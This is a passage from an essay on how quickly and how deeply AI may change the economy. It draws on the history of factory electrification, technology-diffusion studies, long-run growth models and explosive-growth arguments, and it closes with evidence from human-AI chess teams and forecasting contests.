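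Governments could also try to reduce the competition itself. They might agree to limit military uses of AI if each could check that the others were complying. Dafoe thinks global institutions strong enough to govern powerful AI may eventually be necessary, but that building them would be harder than anything governments have managed before. He also warns that concentrating so much power risks tyranny. The Tokugawa peace illustrates this risk, since it depended on hostages and the threat of collective punishment.

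Even a government with no rivals would need to foresee the social effects of new technologies in order to steer them, and people have seldom done so. Farmers who yoked oxen to ploughs in ancient Mesopotamia could not have foreseen effects on women's employment in the year 2000. Among the earliest surviving products of the press at Mainz are indulgences, certificates that the Church issued to donors to reduce the punishment for their sins. Churchmen had good reason to welcome a machine that could print thousands of them. In 1517, more than sixty years later, Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, and printers spread his attack across Germany within weeks.

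The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive. This makes Winner's advice to choose carefully at the start hard to follow. The people in charge of AI would do better to keep their early choices easy to reverse, for example by making sure that a hospital or court can still work without any one system.

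## How quickly the effects of a new technology arrive

How quickly AI's effects arrive matters because people can keep their early choices about it reversible only if they notice those effects in time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades. One of their main precedents is the electrification of American factories.

### The electric dynamo

The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and David replied that an observer in 1900 might have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Thomas Edison had begun selling electric power in 1882, but in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power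 that drove factory machinery.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes the system that electric motors had to replace. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows where the belts could reach them, and a broken shaft stopped a whole room of machines.

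The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept nearly all of the old system of shafts that drove the machines. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so even a 25 per cent saving on energy reduced the total cost by less than 1 per cent.

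The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Without shafts, a manufacturer could arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Manufacturers with good results were probably more likely to report them at engineering meetings. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system, so he clearly had reasons other than saving coal.

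Most factories were slow to adopt electric motors, even though the gains were already visible in 1901. Electric motors supplied a quarter of factory power in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that the old steam-powered plants still worked, so it wasn't profitable to scrap them. Power from the regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until about 1914. When firms built new plants in the 1920s, they could design single-storey factories around separate motors. For the previous three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929 the gap was more than 5 per cent a year, and it widened in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

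David and Wright credit higher wages as well as electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. That gave employers a strong reason to use their workers more efficiently, even without electricity.

The comparison with Solow's computers is also a little misleading, because dynamos weren't everywhere in 1900. Much of the delay was the time motors took to reach factories, and productivity began to surge at about the time electric motors drove most of the machinery. If another technology reached most workplaces in five years, we couldn't infer from the dynamo's forty-year delay how much longer people would need to reorganise their work around it.

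### Adoption lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Later studies that followed more technologies found much the same, with averages of 42 years in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) and 41 in Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*

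Records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how its use grew. Use tends to rise steeply at first and then more gently, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started recently. In a 2008 draft of their paper, they estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. They left out about a third of the cases because the method didn't give a plausible and precise date for them.

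The lags have shrunk steadily. The draft reports that technologies invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster on average, a trend that began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn add that it cannot go on forever. Fink and colleagues' estimates show both the fall and the exceptions:

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
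| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The short lags for recent technologies in this table are partly an effect of the method. 4G was invented in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so its measured lag could not exceed 14 years, even if some countries eventually took fifty. Fink and colleagues also count people as having 4G if they live where there is a signal, whether or not they own a phone. AI isn't in the table, and extending the trend to it would suggest a lag of almost nothing, partly for these reasons.

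How long AI took to reach ordinary users would depend mainly on which date one treats as its invention. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple neural network in 1958, researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The delay is more than sixty years if counted from 1958 and zero if counted from ChatGPT's release.

These averages also measure only when a technology arrives, which can be long before it has any large effect. Fink and colleagues therefore estimate separately how heavily each country uses a technology after adopting it, and find that developing economies use technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as rich ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the amount of use doesn't follow the same curve as ownership. The share of people who own a technology usually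 follows an S-curve, which flattens once nearly everyone has it. Use can keep growing after that, because an office that bought its first computer in 1985 could go on finding new work for computers for decades.

### Whether AI is spreading faster

Access to AI has spread very fast. The foreword to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, says that the telegraph took decades to spread worldwide, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in a month, though the usual estimate is two months. In October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI said that 800 million people were using it every week. By comparison, four years after Edison began selling electric power, American factories and workshops had about 250 of the first practical electric motors.

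The comparison is biased in AI's favour, because somebody had to make and install each of those motors. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) within two years of its first mass-market product. Personal computers, which people had to buy, had reached only 20 per cent after three years.

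The spread of generative AI looks less impressive when measured by hours of use. The same survey, from August 2024, implied that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. A follow-up by the same economists, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that by August 2025 about 55 per cent of adults used it and the share of working hours had grown quickly, to 5.7 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, depending on the measure, generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer. They may be right, but showing it would require figures for the hours people spent on computers in the early 1980s.

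The results of surveys of firms depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in producing goods or services during the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from about 4 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent. An accountant who used a chatbot to draft letters might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The change of wording therefore raised the figure more than two years of real growth had, and combining the two series would falsely suggest a sudden boom in AI use.

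Revenue avoids some of these problems, because people seldom keep paying for a tool they don't use. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Few companies of that size have grown so fast. But $20 billion is less than a thousandth of the American economy, and revenue doesn't measure how much more people produce with the tool.

AI's measured effects on output resemble those of electric motors in 1901, in that they are large in particular places but hard to find in the total. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations where chatbots should be useful and found average time savings of about 3 per cent, with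 no clear effect on earnings. Bick and his colleagues estimate from people's own reports that generative AI may have raised American labour productivity by up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT appeared. This figure is probably closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them and some will not spend the saved time working.

Very few firms seem to have reorganised around AI as factories eventually did around separate motors. Narayanan describes software teams whose AI writes nearly all the code but who ship only moderately faster. They resemble a mill that used an electric motor to turn the old shafts. Factories took nearly forty years to reorganise around electricity, and it is too early to say whether firms will reorganise around AI any faster.

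### The argument over speed

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly, based partly on how many hours people use it and partly on fields where mistakes are dangerous. In those fields, they point to hospitals and courts that still use old statistical methods, and to the strict requirements that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Union's AI Act put on high-risk systems.

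Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, argues that they are watching the most cautious adopters, whereas the boldest will set the pace. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, but a doctor can now seek a second opinion by typing a treatment plan into ChatGPT. Alexander, a doctor himself, says he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly, and he cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He thinks a chatbot is general enough, and enough like a human assistant, to fit into almost any job without the institution's help or even its permission.

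This is a good objection, and it has no parallel in the history of the dynamo, because no weaver could have electrified her own loom. His figures are less reliable. He cites a finding that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year, but the American Bar Association's survey for 2024 found that only 30 per cent of lawyers used it. The American Medical Association found that two thirds of doctors used some kind of AI that year, but only about one in eight used it to help with diagnosis. A doctor who asks AI whether she has missed anything is still responsible for the answer, so the hospital hasn't yet handed over to AI the decision that its safety rules protect.

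Alexander also denies that hours of use measure importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, he says, yet Amazon changed shopping. In April 2025, several news outlets suggested that the Trump administration had taken its tariff formula from a chatbot, because popular chatbots recommended much the same one. The government denied it. If it were true, a single session would have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the total hours worked with AI.

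Alexander thinks the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armies. The laboratories can use each new model in their own research immediately. A survey found that 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, and Alexander had not expected anything like that until late 2026.

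The two sides are partly answering different questions. The average adopter matters most for the economy, because a country can't become much richer while most of its hospitals, builders and schools work as before. But one army or laboratory can act without waiting for anyone else, so power and danger depend most on the boldest adopter. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is good on the economy but bears much less on armies, which their essay leaves out.

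They also disagree about how fast developers can make AI reliable. Alexander responds to their example of self-driving cars by saying that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. He concludes that the cars took so long because AI needs far more data than people do, and that this could change. He seems right about learning, but even if a car learned quickly, a regulator would still need millions of miles of driving to find out whether it had a rare, fatal fault.

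The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, thinks people are taking up generative AI in an ordinary way. He describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. In his account, hype encourages people to experiment, and early users show others what is possible. The others then try it and keep what works for them. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to explain, and people stop using things that disappoint them.

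Vinsel says we already know that the technology is useful for historical research. His account fits Alexander's doctors quite well, because they too tried a tool, found it helpful and told their colleagues. But it describes how adoption happens, not how long it takes, and the same steps could take five years or fifty. He also notes that when a company forces a tool on its staff, the managers are the adopters, and they may judge its usefulness by the wage bill.

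### Slow change and large change

A technology whose effects arrive slowly can still change nearly everything. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) argues that the "eventual breadth and depth" of such a change reveals more about it than its pace does. He sees the breadth as one reason for the slowness, because a new general-purpose technology needs new buildings, skills, laws and habits, and people have to develop these together, which usually takes decades. Fink and colleagues' table is consistent with this. Electricity took an average of 49 years to arrive and 4G took two, but hardly anyone would choose to give up electricity rather than 4G.

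David also warns against two mistakes that observers make early on. Enthusiasts see clearly where a technology will eventually lead but overlook the immediate obstacles. Sceptics conclude that the technology was overhyped when the gains don't appear on time. Someone who visited American factories in 1900 and found motors turning the old shafts could easily have made the second mistake. But David doesn't think success is guaranteed, because firms may spend years on methods that turn out not to work.

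If machines did end up making most decisions, the slow timetable that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would only give people more time to prepare or object.

### What the figures for 2030 could show

Some figures will be nearly useless for deciding who was right. Both sides expect almost everyone to have access to AI, so another billion users would prove little. Slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't count against Alexander's view, because he admits that there will be laggards.

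The case for slow diffusion would be very weak if, by 2030, people used AI for more than half of all working hours and hospitals, courts and insurers routinely let AI make important decisions that nobody checked. Productivity growth like that of the 1920s would also be evidence against slow diffusion, particularly if it appeared in most industries and was fastest in those that used AI most. One year of high growth would not be enough, since the 1920s surge had more than one cause.

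Alexander predicts that the time people spend using AI will rise quickly, so it would count against him if they still used it for less than about 10 per cent of their working hours in 2030. The evidence against his side would be stronger if laboratories, governments and armies had used the best models heavily for years and the laboratories' own research had barely sped up, because his argument depends on those adopters. The absence of strong AGI by 2030 would be weaker evidence, since two of the three *AI 2027* forecasters who signed the joint article put their median dates later than that.

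If people used chatbots for half their working hours but productivity hardly changed, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about how quickly people adopt AI and right that reorganising work takes longer.

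## The farming and industrial revolutions as precedents

Farming and industry each seem to have multiplied the world economy's growth rate many times over, which is the main reason for putting them in a class above electricity. Electric motors and computers changed how people work, but neither clearly changed the growth rate. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson points out that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology had much visible effect on the figures.

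### What the two revolutions changed

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser gathered estimates of human well-being going back to 1000 BCE to compare the change that followed industrialisation with the ordinary fluctuations before it. His energy figures come from the historian Ian Morris and cover the most developed part of the West.

| Measure | Around 1800 or before | 2000 |
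|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 25 to 30 years | About 66 years |
| Output per person, in 1990 dollars | $90 to $200 | $6,539 |
| Energy used per person per day | About 38,000 kilocalories | About 230,000 kilocalories |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Under 1% | Over half |

Before 1800, average life expectancy probably varied by only about five years. Even the Black Death, which by Muehlhauser's estimate killed nearly a tenth of humanity, had no lasting effect on these trends. In a companion post, *Three wild speculations*, he sums up recorded history: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened."

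The income figures, which come from the economist Brad DeLong, may exaggerate the rise. The economic historian Angus Maddison put bare subsistence at about $400 a year in 1990 dollars. Starting from $400, income rose about sixteenfold rather than more than thirtyfold, which is still far more than any earlier change. More seriously, Muehlhauser found no usable long-run figures for happiness, community life or slavery. He also assumes that industrialisation caused the improvements, and says that this could well be wrong.

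Bret Devereaux's blog essay *Collections* (2022), on why Rome had no industrial revolution, argues that access to entirely new sources of energy set industry apart. A farming society gets most of its power from muscles, which it has to feed from its land. Coal let people use far more power than their fields and forests could supply.

Muehlhauser leaves out farming because the evidence is so poor, but bones suggest that farming did not make people healthier at first. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Early farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than expected, relative to the hunter-gatherers before them. When the team allowed for ancestry, the gap shrank to just under 3 centimetres, and this smaller gap could be due to chance.

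Farming let far more people live on the same land, and most of them settled near their fields and stores. People in the Middle East were growing crops by about 9000 BCE, but cities and states such as Uruk, in what is now Iraq, did not appear there until more than 5,000 years later. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) found that complex states tended to arise where cereals greatly outyielded roots and tubers, rather than simply where the land was fertile. They think this is because a ruler can seize stored grain, whereas cassava rots soon after harvest.

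Farming mostly increased the number of people and may have made them shorter, while industry eventually made people richer. Their common feature is faster growth in total output, so the case for treating the two revolutions as one class depends on how well anyone can measure growth in the distant past.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) models history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Nobody recorded output for most of history, but most people lived close to subsistence, so population size gives a rough idea of how much they produced.

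His estimate for hunting shows how this works. There were perhaps 10,000 protohumans two million years ago, and about 4 million humans when farming began. That is a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings, so the population doubled about every 230,000 years on average. Hanson fitted a curve to all the estimates together and got slightly different figures. He used rounder ones in the 2008 article:

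| Mode | Doubling time, fitted model | Speed-up | Doubling time, 2008 article | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 15 years | 60 times |
| Next, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 144 to 246 times | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60 to 250 times |

Hanson estimated the doubling time of the next growth mode by assuming that it would speed up growth about as much as an earlier one had. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by 246 gives 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 144 gives 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow several-million-fold in a year. The 2008 article gives a range of "a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives the longer times in the table.

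The world economy has never doubled as fast as the 6.3-year figure implies. Hanson explains that industry was still taking over from the older mode and would not become the larger part of the economy until about 2020. If so, growth should have kept speeding up. But in the estimates David Roodman (2020) uses in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, which is longer than the 15 years Hanson started from.

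Hanson also tested his models by fitting them only to figures up to 1900 and checking their predictions for the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold. A four-mode version predicted 35-fold growth, while the three-mode version in the table, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold. The four-mode version's estimate of the next doubling time is much less precise, however, ranging from about 18 days to 4 years.

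Two transitions are too few to support a precise forecast. If there is another, and its speed-up comes from the same distribution as the earlier two, it is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between 144 and 246. The figures are even weaker evidence about whether another transition will happen, because every mode looks permanent until it ends. Hanson adds a much earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, but admits that this is not obviously economic growth. The abstract of a later version of the paper, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

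### A single accelerating curve

Roodman considers a different reading, in which growth has been accelerating all along. A larger economy feeds more people, more people have more ideas, and the ideas make the economy larger still. A simple equation expresses this loop:

g = s × y^B

Here y is world output, g is its annual growth rate, s is a constant and B measures the strength of the feedback. Output doubles at regular intervals if B is 0, but each doubling comes sooner than the last if B is greater than 0. Roodman puts B at about 0.55 in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a 2020 post by Ben Garfinkel.

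With B at 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. If the first doubling took 20 years, the next would take about 14 and the one after that about 9. The infinitely many doublings after the first would take about 43 years in total. The equation therefore predicts infinite output on a definite date.

Roodman added random shocks to this equation and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. He doesn't believe output will become infinite. In the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he finds that including natural resources in the model removes the infinity, and that explosive growth can then end in collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable over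 the long run than a century of steady growth in rich countries suggests.

An earlier prediction gives reason to be sceptical about such dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The world has a little over 8 billion people, and its population growth has been slowing since 1968.

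The model also fits the best-recorded centuries badly. When Roodman used only the earlier figures to predict each later one, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of his simulations. This suggests the industrial revolution was a real break from the earlier trend. The research group AI Impacts found it almost exactly on trend in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, but calls its own analysis very crude. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

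The slowdown may have come from a break in the loop. As people became richer, they began to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that ideas also seem to get harder to find. If so, steady growth may require a growing number of researchers, and it is not surprising that growth in rich countries has not accelerated since about 1880.

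### The ancient data

Garfinkel argues in a post that most estimates of growth before modern times are too unreliable to show a long acceleration. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer made the best-known case for such an acceleration, but as far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Errors in these figures can reverse the result. The widely used estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones give 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. By these estimates, population doubled about every 1,850 years before 1 CE and about every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth appears to have accelerated. But if there were 255 million people in 1 CE, 50% more than estimated, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which would mean growth slowed. Nobody counted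 most of the people alive in 1 CE, so an error of that size is quite possible.

Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. He thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers. In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that the ancient figures are very poor, but argues that if we ignore them, we should fall back on the simpler theory, which he takes to be continuous acceleration. He says it needs fewer adjustable parameters than a series of separate growth modes and fits the period since 1500 better.

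Roodman's comment makes the narrower point that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth rises in exact proportion to output, which would make B equal to 1. Any B above 0 still leads to an explosion, so evidence that B isn't 1 doesn't count against acceleration. Roodman is right about the equation, but if we can't tell from the figures whether growth was speeding up or slowing down, we can't tell whether B is above 0 either. He accepts that growth may have come in bursts and that the bursts may be over.

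Hanson's modes depend on much the same figures for ancient times, so Garfinkel's criticism applies to them too. The record doesn't show whether growth tends to accelerate by itself. Anyone who forecasts much faster growth therefore needs a reason to think that AI in particular would cause it.

### Explosive growth from automated labour

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, which would double world output in under three years. The world economy now grows by about 3 per cent a year.

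His argument is that AI could repair the loop that falling birth rates broke. In a standard textbook model, output depends on technology, A, on capital such as machines and buildings, K, and on labour, L:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

The powers reflect the share of income that goes to wages in rich countries, which is about two thirds. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 26 per cent, because there are too few people to use the new machines. But if AI systems can do the workers' jobs, the country can double its workforce as well as its machines, which by itself would double output. Some of the new AI workers would also do research and improve the technology, so output would more than double. The country could then invest the extra output in still more machines and AI workers, and growth would keep accelerating until something else ran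 short.

Hanson had made a similar argument in 2008. He noted that people take many years to raise and train, while a factory could produce computer workers as fast as anyone wanted them. Like Alexander's fallback argument, this only requires machines to match people in most kinds of mental work.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews the arguments. They also expect AI workers to multiply quickly and restore the old feedback, and they expect a large one-off jump in output if many tasks are automated in a short time. They consider nine objections and think most probably won't be decisive. But they aren't confident that growth will be explosive, mainly because governments might restrict AI and production might run short of physical inputs. Davidson likewise calls explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

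A more fundamental objection is that a few tasks could hold back all the others. Suppose machines do nine tenths of the work at no cost, but people must still do the remaining tenth for every product. If everyone moves to that tenth, output can rise at most tenfold. That would be an enormous gain, but growth would slow again once everyone had moved. Explosive growth could last only if machines also took over most of the remaining work, or if people could do without that work.

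More recent models differ on how much this matters. In 2025 Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI published GATE, a simulation in which growth can become explosive before machines can do every task. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, presents a model based on past automation in the United States. It also predicts faster growth, but output is only about 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19 per cent higher in 2060.

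Jones and Tonetti's estimates are a reasonable guide if AI takes over tasks at roughly the pace of earlier machines, but they will be too low if it moves much faster. Their models therefore can't show whether past automation is the right precedent, because the results depend on whether it is.

The argument from automated labour is still better than extending a curve, because it includes what would have to happen. It would fail if AI could not replace most workers, or if growth were held back by the lack of something money couldn't quickly buy, such as electricity or permission to build. The chance of 30 per cent annual growth in any particular decade is much harder to estimate. Even China, which was copying technology from elsewhere, grew by only about 10 per cent a year during its boom.

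### Sudden jumps in single technologies

Growth figures measure how fast a whole economy changes, but a single technology can improve very suddenly without affecting them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 trends. It measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in 5 years, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

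*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes ten events that each clearly advanced a trend by at least a century of progress at its previous rate. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the first non-stop transatlantic flight.

The atomic bomb is the largest military case of a sudden technological jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Physicists had found a new source of energy, and the US government spent the equivalent of about $23 billion to turn it into a weapon. But the bomb did not clearly make explosive power cheaper.

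Twelve of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, or 32 per cent, had at least one clear jump of a century or more. The share among all technologies is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that it thought likely to contain jumps. It calls the figure a loose upper bound, partly because it may have missed jumps in trends it followed for only a short time. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. That suggests at most about a 1 per cent chance per decade for a single measure, though AI has many measures that could jump.

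Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, but the group had only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet's.

Steady progress can produce a sudden result. Planes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. The first plane to do so was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. AI could have a similarly sudden effect if it improved gradually at every part of a job but could replace the worker only after mastering the last part.

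A jump also needn't matter much. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. The printing press arguably mattered more because it sped up the growth of book production in Western Europe, which had doubled every 104 years before the press and doubled every 43 years afterwards. Hanson describes this kind of change in the whole economy.

### Garfinkel's conditional conclusion

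Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is starting to become a general-purpose technology. Earlier ones, such as electricity and the computer, transformed economies, armies and politics, but usually very gradually and at different times in different places. Despite his doubts about ancient growth, Garfinkel doesn't treat AI as just another technology like electricity.

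He thinks AI could go further. If it eventually replaced human labour in most domains, the closest precedents would be the farming and industrial revolutions. This conclusion rests on the fact that people have supplied most of the labour in every economy so far, and doesn't depend on doubling times or the world's population in 1 CE. AI that made nearly every worker more productive but replaced few of them would still be comparable to electricity.

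## Whether AI remains a tool in human hands

Whether AI makes workers more productive or replaces them depends partly on whether a person working with AI does better than the same AI alone, a question that has already come up in chess. If the person does improve the results, firms have a good reason to keep people involved, but otherwise people will stay in charge only where somebody insists on it.

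### Human-computer teams in chess

In 1968 the international master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet. Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and beat them all. Twelve years later, as world champion, he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue.

In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both he and his opponent could consult a computer. Later "freestyle" tournaments let people and programs enter in any combination. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won one of these tournaments, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were much weaker players than their programs, but they were good at noticing when one program might be wrong and checking it against another.

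As chess programs improved, they made fewer mistakes for a person to catch, and a person who overruled them was more likely to be wrong. People probably stopped helping around 2013, about fifteen years after Kasparov's experiment, though nobody recorded exactly when. Correspondence players are still allowed to use programs, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so whatever the players add is seldom enough to win.

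Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that chess rewards speed and few real tasks need it. This is only partly right. AlphaZero beat the leading program Stockfish in 2017 while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, so it won by judging positions better. But it needed speed to learn that judgement, by playing millions of games against itself in a few hours.

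A better reason to think chess is unusual is that a program can play any number of games and get the result of each one, whereas nobody can rerun an election a million times.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that trained people already perform about as well as possible in many fields, because their remaining errors come from chance. On this basis, they made two predictions in April 2025. One was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. AI could match such a team without contradicting this prediction.

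AI systems now forecast roughly as well as professional human forecasters. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its professionals by mid-2027. Its spring tournament then compared a team of bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions, on topics ranging from business to elections. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and scored the teams against each other. A score of zero meant a tie, and a negative score meant the professionals did better. The bots scored −1.25, with a margin of error from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team might have been better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03.

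The professionals looked stronger as individuals, since nine of the ten beat every bot. But in September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A month earlier, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had warned that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

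The claim of parity also rests on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that includes superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One system ranked slightly higher on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

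Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. It also objects that few of the questions were about geopolitics, and gives the example of a question on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objections are fair because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams and geopolitics.

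Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) reanalysed ForecastBench in August and found that no entrant reliably beat the price it had been shown. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. If people, markets and AI all reach about the same accuracy, that could be because they are near a limit set by chance, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or because people and AI are both looking at the market price.

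Elections would be a more direct test. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that its forecasters had an average error score (lower is better) of 0.086 on 16 races the day before the vote, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting had not finished. The comparison included no AI system. The superforecasters were also more confident than the market in several Democrats who won, so they may have been right about one national swing rather than 16 separate races.

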